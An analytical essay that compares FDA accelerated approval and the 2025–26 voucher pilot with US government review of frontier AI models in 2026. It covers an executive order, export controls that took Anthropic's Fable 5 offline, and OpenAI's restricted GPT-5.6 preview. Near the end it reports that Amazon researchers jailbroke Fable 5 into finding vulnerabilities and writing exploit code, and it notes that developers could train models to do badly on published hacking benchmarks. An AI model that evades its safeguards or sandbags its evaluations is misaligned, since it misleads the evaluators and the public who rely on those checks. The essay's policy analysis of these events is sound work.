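Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in 2011 because, in a trial, fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. This was an early clinical result, not a surrogate, but the reasoning was similar. Premature birth harms babies, so preventing it should make them healthier. The trial was too small to test whether it did, so the FDA required a confirmatory trial.

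The second trial, with nearly four times as many women, found no significant improvement in the babies' health and no reduction in premature births. The link between premature birth and harm to babies was sound, but the earlier reduction in premature births did not reappear.

| Date | Step | Time since approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena | – |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 9 years 8 months |
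| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the company a hearing | 10 years 6 months |
| 17–19 October 2022 | The hearing takes place | 11 years 8 months |
| 6 April 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena and its generic versions | 12 years 2 months |

The final date comes from the Indian Health Service (2023). The arguments at the hearing are in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* by Witten (2023), the FDA official who presided. Covis, which owned the drug by then, said the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States, and pointed to an apparent benefit in a subgroup of 87 higher-risk women. The FDA's drug centre considered the company's analyses exploratory. It's easy to find a subgroup that seems to benefit after the results are in, and the centre found no effect in any of the subgroups it had chosen in advance.

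Covis also argued that a new trial would be easier if Makena stayed on sale. The patient representative on the advisory committee thought it would be harder, because a woman offered a trial in which she might get a placebo could get the drug from her doctor instead. Another member, Dr Ellenberg, said, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." The committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during another trial.

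Women took Makena for years without a proven benefit, despite known risks that included blood clots and allergic reactions. Most of the delay in removing it from the market came before the FDA proposed withdrawal, but the procedure then took another two and a half years.

### How often the benefit appeared

Cancer drugs now make up most accelerated approvals, so research on them gives a wider view. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study by Edward Cliff and colleagues of 46 uses that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017. The study followed them until companies had had at least five years to finish their trials. Beakes-Read and her co-authors, who worked for the drug company Amgen, counted approvals for all diseases.

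| Study | Approvals | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 167 for cancer, 1992–2022 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Cliff's study, from AACR | 46 for cancer, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | 278 for all diseases, 1992–2021 | 50% | 12% | 38% |

More of the Amgen group's approvals were still open partly because many were recent.

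Conversion to regular approval doesn't always mean patients live longer. Cliff's team judged that only 43% of the 46 uses had shown a clinical benefit, although the FDA had converted 63%. Across all the conversions they studied, 40% relied on longer survival, 44% on a longer time before the cancer grew, and most of the rest on tumour shrinkage, often the same kind of evidence that had supported the first approval. Woodcock and Marks object that companies can't always test survival and that other clinical endpoints can verify a benefit. That is reasonable for slow cancers, where patients take several treatments in turn, but tumour shrinkage confirms little when it was also the surrogate used for the first approval.

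Confirmatory trials often finish late. HCPLive reports a study in which 54 of 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 were late. Half of the late trials had finished by then, typically a year after the deadline. The US health department's inspector general found 104 approvals with unfinished trials, 35 of them behind schedule, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *OIG: One-Third of Accelerated Approvals Have Delayed Confirmatory Trials*. Four of those 35 were between five and nearly twelve years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose trials were overdue, according to AJMC (2025).

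The Amgen paper argues that critics judge the programme by a few outliers. It examined 30 approvals that had been open for longer than the median of 3.2 years and found 22 on schedule. But 12 of those 22 were on schedule only because the companies had revised their milestones with the FDA. Some revisions had good reasons, such as the pandemic, but deadlines are a weak check on companies if they can be revised.

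*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that the most beneficial drugs tend to finish their confirmatory trials soonest, so a late trial may be a sign that a drug is less beneficial.

### The 2022 reform

Some companies had not enrolled any patients in their confirmatory trials, or even settled the trial plans, more than a year after accelerated approval, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is "Underway"*. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval or start within a set time afterwards. The agency can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, as FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence* (2025) explains. Companies must report progress every six months, according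 to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

The 1992 rule already said that these trials would "usually" be under way at approval, and the reform lets the FDA require this. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval*, the FDA's draft guidance allows the agency to require complete enrolment in some cases, with limited exceptions such as some rare diseases.

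A study by Tibau and colleagues provides some support for starting confirmatory trials before approval. Among the drugs the FDA eventually withdrew, the median time on sale was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial had started before approval and 7.3 years if it hadn't. The comparison covers only 31 withdrawals, and the two groups overlapped widely. Still, starting early has an obvious advantage in recruiting patients, who have less reason to risk a placebo once they can get the drug by prescription.

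The law also shortened the procedure for withdrawal. A company can now ask for a meeting with the commissioner and appeal in writing, instead of having a hearing like the one on Makena, which predated the new procedure. Cancer withdrawals had become faster before the reform, so any further improvement would be hard to credit to the law alone.

### What early access gained

The best argument for accelerated approval is that some patients would otherwise have died waiting. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 Medicare patients received the drugs during the period of early access and together gained an estimated 76,000 years of life.

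Patients gained an average of about five months of life from early access, but the gains were very uneven. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the total gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that the FDA later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare about $20 billion more than existing treatment, or $263,000 for each year of life gained.

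The estimate comes from a model, not a count of survivors. When a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers assigned it to one with a survival benefit, which probably raised the total. They also counted only survival, so a drug that relieved symptoms without prolonging life added nothing to the total.

Nobody could have been sure in 2014 which three drugs would turn out best, but the FDA had some clues. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs whose early trials scored low on a European scale of clinical benefit had 4.6 times the odds of later withdrawal. A more selective programme might have kept most of the gain and exposed fewer patients to drugs that didn't help.

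### Capability tests as surrogates

An AI regulator would have a similar problem, because the harm it wants to prevent, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, mostly happens after release. Evaluators therefore measure something they can observe before release, such as whether the model can complete a simulated attack.

A high score doesn't mean that attacks will follow, because an attacker also needs a motive, a poorly defended target and a way around the model's safeguards. A model with a low score may still be dangerous, because the score may reflect only a weak test set-up. Studies with novices come closer to measuring real harm, but they take longer.

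By the FDA's standards, most capability tests would probably be at best "reasonably likely" to predict harm, and some would fall short of that. The FDA learned to trust viral load by seeing how patients fared on many HIV drugs. Evaluators have little comparable data linking a model's scores to the harm people later did with it. A regulator could start collecting that data by requiring developers to report misuse and comparing the reports with the tests' predictions. It could also follow the 2022 reform by requiring monitoring to be running before release, with agreement on which incidents to count and how many would lead to restrictions. Because new models replace old ones so quickly, the monitoring would have to produce results within days or weeks.

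A misleading surrogate endpoint usually lets an ineffective drug onto the market, but a capability test that misses something could lead to the release of a dangerous model. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious of reassuring test results than of alarming ones.

### Limited release as restricted distribution

A developer can also release a model to a small group first. If the main worry is hacking, the developer might give the model to security teams at banks and hospitals, check who they are, and log how they use it. This resembles restricting a drug to trained doctors and selected hospitals. The 1992 rule requires restrictions to be proportionate to the specific safety concern, so a regulator might let everyone use the model for ordinary work and reserve its hacking abilities for the security teams.

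A limited release to security teams would give the regulator some of the evidence it needs. It could reveal accidents, such as a model damaging a system while testing it. But security teams have little reason to misuse the model, so a few months without incident would not show how criminals would use it. Evaluators would still have to try to break the safeguards before a wider release.

### Who bears the risk

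People with HIV could reasonably ask for drugs with uncertain effects because they would bear most of the consequences. A cancer patient who takes a provisionally approved drug may also benefit from it, and can discuss the risks with a doctor. But someone whose hospital goes offline in a cyberattack may never have used the AI model that helped the attacker, and had no chance to refuse the risk.

Some drugs also put people other than the patient at risk. At the Makena hearing, the FDA cited a study linking the drug's active ingredient to cancer in people exposed to it in the womb, though the agency treated this only as a potential risk. And an AI model can benefit people who never use it, for instance when security teams use it to find and fix flaws in widely used software. Early release may therefore sometimes be justified, but a regulator would have to weigh the risk to outsiders itself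 rather than rely on the willingness of the developer's customers to accept it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Accelerated approval depends on the FDA being able to reverse its decisions. When the agency withdrew Makena's approval, shipping the drug between states became illegal. The FDA acknowledged that some stock remained in circulation, though it would eventually run out or expire. By contrast, a developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off every user the same day.

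Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy indefinitely and train the safeguards away. A regulator could therefore provisionally approve a model that stays on the developer's computers, and require much stronger evidence before the developer publishes the weights. Logs from hosted use could supply part of that evidence by showing how people try to misuse the model. They would not show what people could do without the safeguards, so evaluators would also have to remove the safeguards and test the result.

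## The FDA's one-to-two-month voucher reviews

In June 2025 the FDA announced that it would decide on some drugs within one to two months of receiving a complete application, instead of the usual 10 to 12. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, called the pilot the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. Each voucher covered one company's product, and the company couldn't transfer it. Congress had approved the FDA's other programmes for faster review, but the agency described this one mostly on its website, according to the Associated Press's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*.

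### How a review could take two months

A company had to send its manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, or 120 days if the FDA expected to inspect foreign factories. Makary wanted companies to submit most of the application before their trials had finished. FDA staff would stay in close contact with the company, and the company had to answer their questions promptly.

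Senior officials would then discuss the drug with its reviewers at a one-day meeting. Makary, a cancer surgeon, modelled this on hospital tumour boards, where specialists discuss a patient's treatment. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), a staff manual from January, sets out the procedure. The commissioner chairs the council but doesn't vote on whether a drug is approvable. The other members include his deputy, the chief medical officer and the directors of the two centres that approve medicines. Members receive the reviewers' papers three to five days before the meeting. They vote on a recommendation to the centre director, who must explain the final recommendation in writing.

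Suppose a company sends the FDA its manufacturing data on 4 January 2027 and completes its application on 5 March. With a voucher, it could expect a decision by early May, about when the FDA would normally finish deciding whether to accept the application for review (4 May). Without a voucher, priority review would take until 4 November and standard review until 4 March 2028.

Reading the manufacturing data 60 days early accounts for about two of the ten months saved compared with standard review. The rest would have to come from a shorter filing check and a much faster review. The FDA said its standards for safety and effectiveness would stay the same.

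### Twelve approvals and one rejection

The FDA awarded 22 vouchers between October 2025 and May 2026, and by mid-November 2026 it had decided on 13 of the products. The FDA's web page *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists 11 approvals. The agency also approved the diabetes drug Tzield in June, bringing the total to 12. The table shows the number of days between the announcements of each voucher and the decision. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, calculated the figures for the first seven approvals (CSPI, 2026).

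| Product | Application | Voucher | Decision | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR | Return of an old antibiotic | 16 October 2025 | Approved 9 December 2025 | 54 |
| Bitopertin | New drug, painful sensitivity to sunlight | 16 October 2025 | Rejected 13 February 2026 | 120 |
| Hernexeos | New use, lung cancer | 6 November 2025 | Approved 26 February 2026 | 112 |
| Tecvayli with Darzalex | New combination, multiple myeloma | 15 December 2025 | Approved 5 March 2026 | 80 |
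| Wegovy | Higher dose, obesity | 6 November 2025 | Approved 19 March 2026 | 133 |
| Foundayo | New drug, obesity | 6 November 2025 | Approved 1 April 2026 | 146 |
| Otarmeni | New gene therapy, hearing loss | 16 October 2025 | Approved 23 April 2026 | 189 |
| Bizengri | New use, bile duct cancer | 5 May 2026 | Approved 8 May 2026 | 3 |
| Tzield | New use, type 1 diabetes | 16 October 2025 | Approved June 2026 | about 240 |
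| Casgevy | Younger patients, sickle cell disease | 6 November 2025 | Approved 1 July 2026 | 237 |
| Lipfendra | New drug, high cholesterol | 19 December 2025 | Approved 17 July 2026 | 210 |
| Rasonque | New drug, pancreatic cancer | 16 October 2025 | Approved 26 August 2026 | 314 |
| Jemperli | New use, rectal cancer | 6 November 2025 | Approved 19 October 2026 | 347 |

The time from voucher to approval is a poor measure of review time, because the FDA could award a voucher at any stage. Bizengri's came three days before approval, when the review must have been almost over. Other companies probably received theirs before applying for approval. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that the first four approvals all met the two-month target. Three of them came more than two months after the voucher, so BioSpace was presumably counting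 from the application. CSPI asked the FDA to publish the time from application to decision for every drug.

Reuters found that the pilot brought several approvals forward by eight months or more, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). But Rasonque took about as long as breakthrough cancer drugs usually do.

Only four of the twelve approved products were new to the US market: Foundayo, Otarmeni, Lipfendra and Rasonque. Reviewers already knew a good deal about the other eight. FDA staff recommended some of the early products, choosing ones they could review quickly, according to the Associated Press. The pilot's best times are therefore weak evidence of how fast the FDA could safely review an ordinary new drug.

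### An old antibiotic

Augmentin XR, the first drug approved with a voucher, was a particularly easy case. It is a slow-release form of a common antibiotic, and the FDA had already approved it in 2002. Americans had been unable to buy it since 2011, according to its maker, USAntibiotics (2025). The FDA awarded the voucher to strengthen domestic drug manufacturing and finished the review in two months.

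The agency had known for more than twenty years that the drug worked, so reviewers could presumably focus on the factory and the product's quality. Bringing a useful antibiotic back sooner was worthwhile, and there was little reason to make it wait behind harder applications.

### A rejected drug for a rare disease

Bitopertin was a much harder case. Disc Medicine developed it for erythropoietic protoporphyria, a rare disease in which the chemical protoporphyrin builds up in red blood cells and makes sunlight painful. The company applied for accelerated approval in September 2025, using a drop in protoporphyrin levels as a surrogate endpoint. FDA staff had earlier advised that this endpoint could be used, according to company filings described by MedCity News.

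The FDA rejected the drug in February 2026. Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher* describes the agency's letter. In the 75-patient main trial, the higher dose lowered protoporphyrin levels by 40%. The FDA accepted that the trial had met its goal but called the reduction "relatively modest". It also found no evidence that patients whose levels fell could tolerate more sun, so it couldn't tell whether the measurement predicted a real benefit. Disc is now running a trial of about 150 patients that measures sun exposure directly.

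The FDA's rejection of bitopertin is good evidence that a voucher didn't guarantee approval. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner who opposes the pilot, told BioSpace that it showed "there is no shoo-in." But the FDA based the rejection on information it already had when it awarded the voucher, according to BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers*. Bitopertin was a poor choice for a two-month review because an unproven surrogate endpoint needs careful judgement. The FDA's real-time cancer reviews largely avoid this problem by excluding applications likely to take longer.

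The review also took up scarce staff time. CSPI cites news reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin and still asked for more time. Even so, Disc got a decision about five months after applying, roughly three months before a priority review decision would have been due.

### A review delayed over safety

Sanofi's Tzield received a voucher for treating children and teenagers who already had symptoms of type 1 diabetes. Reviewers delayed the review by more than a month after reports of a seizure, blood clotting and a death among patients taking the drug, according to internal documents seen by Reuters. It is reassuring that reviewers could slow down when they found something worrying.

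A second disagreement was harder to resolve. Tracy Beth Høeg, a political appointee who was then acting director of the FDA's drug centre, objected to approval at several review meetings and wanted to take the drug to an advisory committee of outside experts. The review team thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and the council favoured approval. Sanofi reportedly asked in May to leave the voucher programme. The FDA approved the drug in June, after Høeg had left her post. Her successor, Michael Davis, described the dispute in a memo reported by BioSpace.

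Høeg was asking for more scrutiny of a drug with a reported death, and the FDA had sent semaglutide to an advisory committee over a less serious finding. Her request might have been sensible even if her involvement, which critics treat as political interference, made the process look political. A public committee meeting would have let outsiders judge her argument. Instead, they learned about it mainly from leaks and a memo written after the decision.

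### Choosing who got a voucher

The FDA gave five grounds for a voucher: responding to a health crisis, offering an innovative treatment, meeting a large unmet need, moving manufacturing to the United States, and making medicines more affordable. These grounds are broad enough to cover most drugs. CSPI searched the FDA's press releases and podcasts and found no stated reason for 13 of the 22 awards. The FDA published its selection procedure in January 2026, after awarding 18 vouchers. Officials could depart from the procedure when the programme's needs justified it.

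The link between vouchers and drug pricing deals drew the most suspicion. CSPI counted ten vouchers for drugs sold by companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. The Associated Press reported that FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk before a news conference where President Trump announced lower prices for their obesity drugs.

The count alone doesn't prove favouritism, because large companies sell many promising drugs and are the obvious targets for pricing deals. The FDA had also openly listed affordability as a ground for awarding vouchers since July 2025. The better objection is that a lower price gives a reviewer no information about whether a drug is safe, and the agency has said it has no legal authority to control prices.

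Compass Pathways' psilocybin treatment for depression was on the FDA's shortlist for a voucher in October 2025 but did not get one. On 18 April 2026 Trump ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later Compass and two other developers received them. The timing suggests that Compass got its voucher because of the president's order, though its drug may have deserved faster review all along.

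### Skipped steps and missing signatures

Staff reviewing Lilly's obesity pill, later sold as Foundayo, came under pressure to shorten the 60-day filing check. Lilly asked for one week and accepted two, according to the Associated Press. When reviewers said that some data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, a senior official reportedly told them, "If the science is sound then you can overlook the regulations." The quote comes from an anonymous account of one meeting, and the health department declined to discuss the review. If the account is accurate, the FDA weakened its completeness rule for this drug.

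Officials seemed unsure who should sign the approvals. They normally sign only after working closely with the reviewers, because they are certifying that the drug meets the legal standard and may have to defend the decision in court. The Associated Press reported in January 2026 that the drug centre's director, George Tidmarsh, had declined to sign approvals under the pilot because of legal doubts. Sara Brenner, Makary's deputy, later declined as well, although she had praised the pilot at its launch. The task then fell to Mallika Mundkur, the deputy chief medical officer.

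The staff manual published that month leaves approval with the centres, under their normal procedures. Its example of the official who chooses which drugs get vouchers is the deputy chief medical officer. If both accounts were accurate at the same time, one person was choosing drugs for vouchers and also signing their approvals.

CSPI also argues that fast reviews endanger patients. It cites a study of drugs approved from 1997 to 2014, in which drugs from the FDA's older expedited programmes had a 38% higher rate of safety-related label changes than other drugs. That is a reason to watch voucher drugs closely, but some of the older programmes also accept less evidence, so the study can't isolate the effect of a shorter review. Most voucher drugs haven't been on sale for their new uses long enough to show whether reviewers missed anything.

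### The defence and the apparent end

The FDA's main defence was that frequent contact with companies removes wasted time without lowering standards. It treated the one-to-two-month target as flexible, and reviewers could ask for extensions. Dan Troy, a former FDA chief counsel, thought federal law gives the commissioner broad freedom to reorganise reviews.

Companies generally liked the pilot. Dompé, which holds a voucher for an eye drug, said it would help patients get the treatment sooner. The pilot's strong cases included Johnson & Johnson's combination of Tecvayli and Darzalex, which cut deaths by 54% in a large multiple myeloma trial. The FDA itself offered the voucher after seeing the results. But at a public hearing in June 2026, Johnson & Johnson and Merck joined others in asking for clearer rules on selection and review.

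Makary had left under pressure the month before. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since, and the council has stopped meeting, according to a Reuters report of 12 November described in BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The agency approved Lipfendra and Rasonque without the council. Companies can still apply for vouchers, but the FDA reportedly does not act on the applications.

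The health department says that it has not shelved the pilot, that work is continuing, and that the FDA is using comments from the hearing to improve the pilot. According to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*, career staff have reportedly taken back control of timetables for the nine undecided products, which may return to ordinary review times. One of them is psilocybin from Compass, which completed its application three days before the Reuters report.

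### Speed and discretion in AI reviews

The pilot's short deadlines caused some of its problems, such as the rushed filing check and the strain on the dermatology division. An AI regulator could face similar trouble if it tried to review a model in a few days. Evaluators might have to accept a file that was missing safeguard tests because the developer had already planned the release. Keeping the shortest reviews for simple cases would help.

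Other problems came from officials' freedom to choose who received vouchers, and a slower review would not have prevented them. Giving a voucher in return for lower prices, for example, would have been just as questionable if the review had taken six months.

Published criteria with exclusions could have kept bitopertin on a longer timetable because its surrogate endpoint was unproven. The FDA would also have had to explain why Compass qualified in April but not in October. The criteria wouldn't have stopped the pricing deals, because affordability was a published ground for awarding vouchers. An AI regulator would therefore need criteria tied to the purpose of the review, so that developers couldn't qualify by offering discounts to government customers or supporting the president's policies.

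Leaving decisions to career reviewers would have settled who signs them, and might have got Tzield approved sooner. It would probably have made no difference to Augmentin XR. The effect on bitopertin is harder to guess, because reviewers had doubts about the data and Vinay Prasad, a senior official on the council, was reportedly sceptical too. Career reviewers can also be wrong, so an AI regulator should let senior officials refer difficult cases to outside experts, with written reasons that the regulator later publishes.

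Favouritism could be especially valuable to an AI developer. If a model typically leads its rivals for about seven weeks, a review one month shorter could be worth more than half that lead. The US government has not published its own framework for reviewing frontier models, which would make such favours hard to detect. Publishing the reason for each fast review, and the number of days from complete file to decision, would let competitors and the public check whether developers were treated equally.

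## Government review of frontier models in the United States in 2026

For about two years the US government tested some frontier models before release, under voluntary arrangements with their developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to make this testing a regular process. While they were still designing it, the government forced one leading model off the market and persuaded the developer of another to hold back its general release.

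### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Much of it deals with protecting government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities from hackers. Section 3, on the release of AI models, gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks.

One was to build a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

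The other job was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that organisations running critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences before others get it.

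The section ends with a clause saying that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

A developer that wants to give a covered model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 could hand it to the government on 30 January, and evaluators would have until 1 March to test it. The order doesn't specify what they should conclude by then, how long the partners should have the model to themselves, or when the public can have it. Nobody has to decide anything when the 30 days end, so the period is not a review clock like the FDA's.

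The order is also narrow, because only hacking ability determines whether a model is covered. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it unless it was also good at hacking.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow releases.

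The dispute makes sense because a lead in AI typically lasts only seven weeks. Ninety days of government access would last almost twice as long as that, while 30 days would take up more than half of the lead and 14 days more than a quarter. A developer could avoid most of this delay by handing over a late checkpoint, but the results might be out of date by the release.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the tech industry. He thought the signed order otherwise differed little from the drafts, and said the industry still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used mandatory powers under a different law.

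### Fable 5 goes offline

The main events of the summer ran as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump | Signed the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic switched them off |
| 25 June (reported) | Two White House offices | Asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 |
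| 26 June | Commerce Department | Let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 26 June | OpenAI | Gave a small group of approved organisations access to GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Lifted the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 9 July | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | A White House official | Confirmed that the framework was final |

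Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, in the weeks before launch the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

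Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. The directive covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone.

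According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tried (at least eight) could write the same exploit code. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at Commerce's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily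 strong.

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to make the bypass look minor. If its comparison is right, the shutdown did little for security, because an attacker could get the same help from models that stayed on sale. But the government reasonably worried that a small hole in the safeguards might be a sign of a bigger one. Only those safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Commerce later cleared for only about 100 companies and agencies. That worry would justify a few days of checking, but 18 days is harder to explain.

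Commerce allowed Mythos 5 back four days before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This is defensible because Mythos 5 went only to organisations the government had approved, much as the FDA can limit a dangerous drug to certain hospitals.

### GPT-5.6 and the list of approved customers

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked the company to release it at first only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

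OpenAI announced three versions of the model, called Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name, got access. According to Fortune (2026), the company sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI had already spent 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks against its safeguards, and planned two more weeks of attacks by people before the general launch.

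The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that Sol's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity all contributed to the government's interest. Officials were therefore considering more than hacking, the only ability that determines whether the executive order covers a model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after the preview began. It had complied with the request, but wrote in its announcement that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the security teams who needed them.

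### A framework that few people have read

Officials had until 1 August to finish the framework. Hess (2026) observed in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that three days before the deadline it was still unclear how the review would work, which models would count as frontier models and whether the process would really be voluntary.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details about its contents. The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

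By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for publication of the review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that large companies had read the framework while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published the hacking tasks in its benchmark, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers would learn what officials were worried about. But officials could publish the steps of the review, the timetable and the kinds of evidence they want without revealing any tasks. The FDA, for instance, publishes guidance on how companies should design trials.

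The executive order lets a small developer that hasn't seen the framework ask the government whether its model is covered. But the developer can't plan its release as a company that has read the framework can, and it might learn late in training that officials expect tests it hasn't run. Fixed written rules usually help small applicants more than large ones, since large ones can send staff to Washington to ask what officials expect.

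### Whether this is already licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, describes the framework as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration rejects that description. When Axios reported that the government had given GPT-5.6 a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and cited the executive order as ruling out mandatory licensing.

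This defence doesn't work for Fable 5. For 18 days Anthropic needed an export licence to let any foreign national use the model. Lutnick wrote in the letter ending the controls that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He also posted that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*).

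The order's clause on licensing did not prevent any of this. It says only that Section 3 doesn't authorise licensing. A later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control, which Commerce could use again.

The official has a better case on GPT-5.6. No law required OpenAI to accept the approved list, and OpenAI said it limited the preview at the government's request. But the request came about two weeks after Commerce had shown what it could do to a competitor. Refusing would have been risky, so it is hard to call OpenAI's choice fully voluntary.

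Two episodes in one month are also weak evidence of a permanent system. Both came before the framework was finished, and Anthropic went on to release three more models by 22 September. Outsiders mostly can't find out whether the government reviewed those models or asked for any changes.

Opponents of licensing have little reason to prefer informal review. A drug company knows what it has to prove and roughly when the FDA will decide, and the FDA gives reasons if it rejects the drug. Anthropic received a letter that gave no reasons. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Several bills in Congress would make some form of review mandatory.

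### The reviewer

The centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6 is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

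CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If it reviewed 20 models a year, it could spend at most $500,000 on each, and doing so would leave nothing for research or writing standards. The FDA's budget in 2021 was about $6 billion. That also paid for regulating food, medical devices and much else, so the comparison is unfair, but $10 million would be enough for AI only if the FDA were overspending enormously.

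CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that Arvind Raman, the head of the institute, took over as acting director. Fall therefore ran the centre through both reviews and left less than two weeks after GPT-5.6 came out. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

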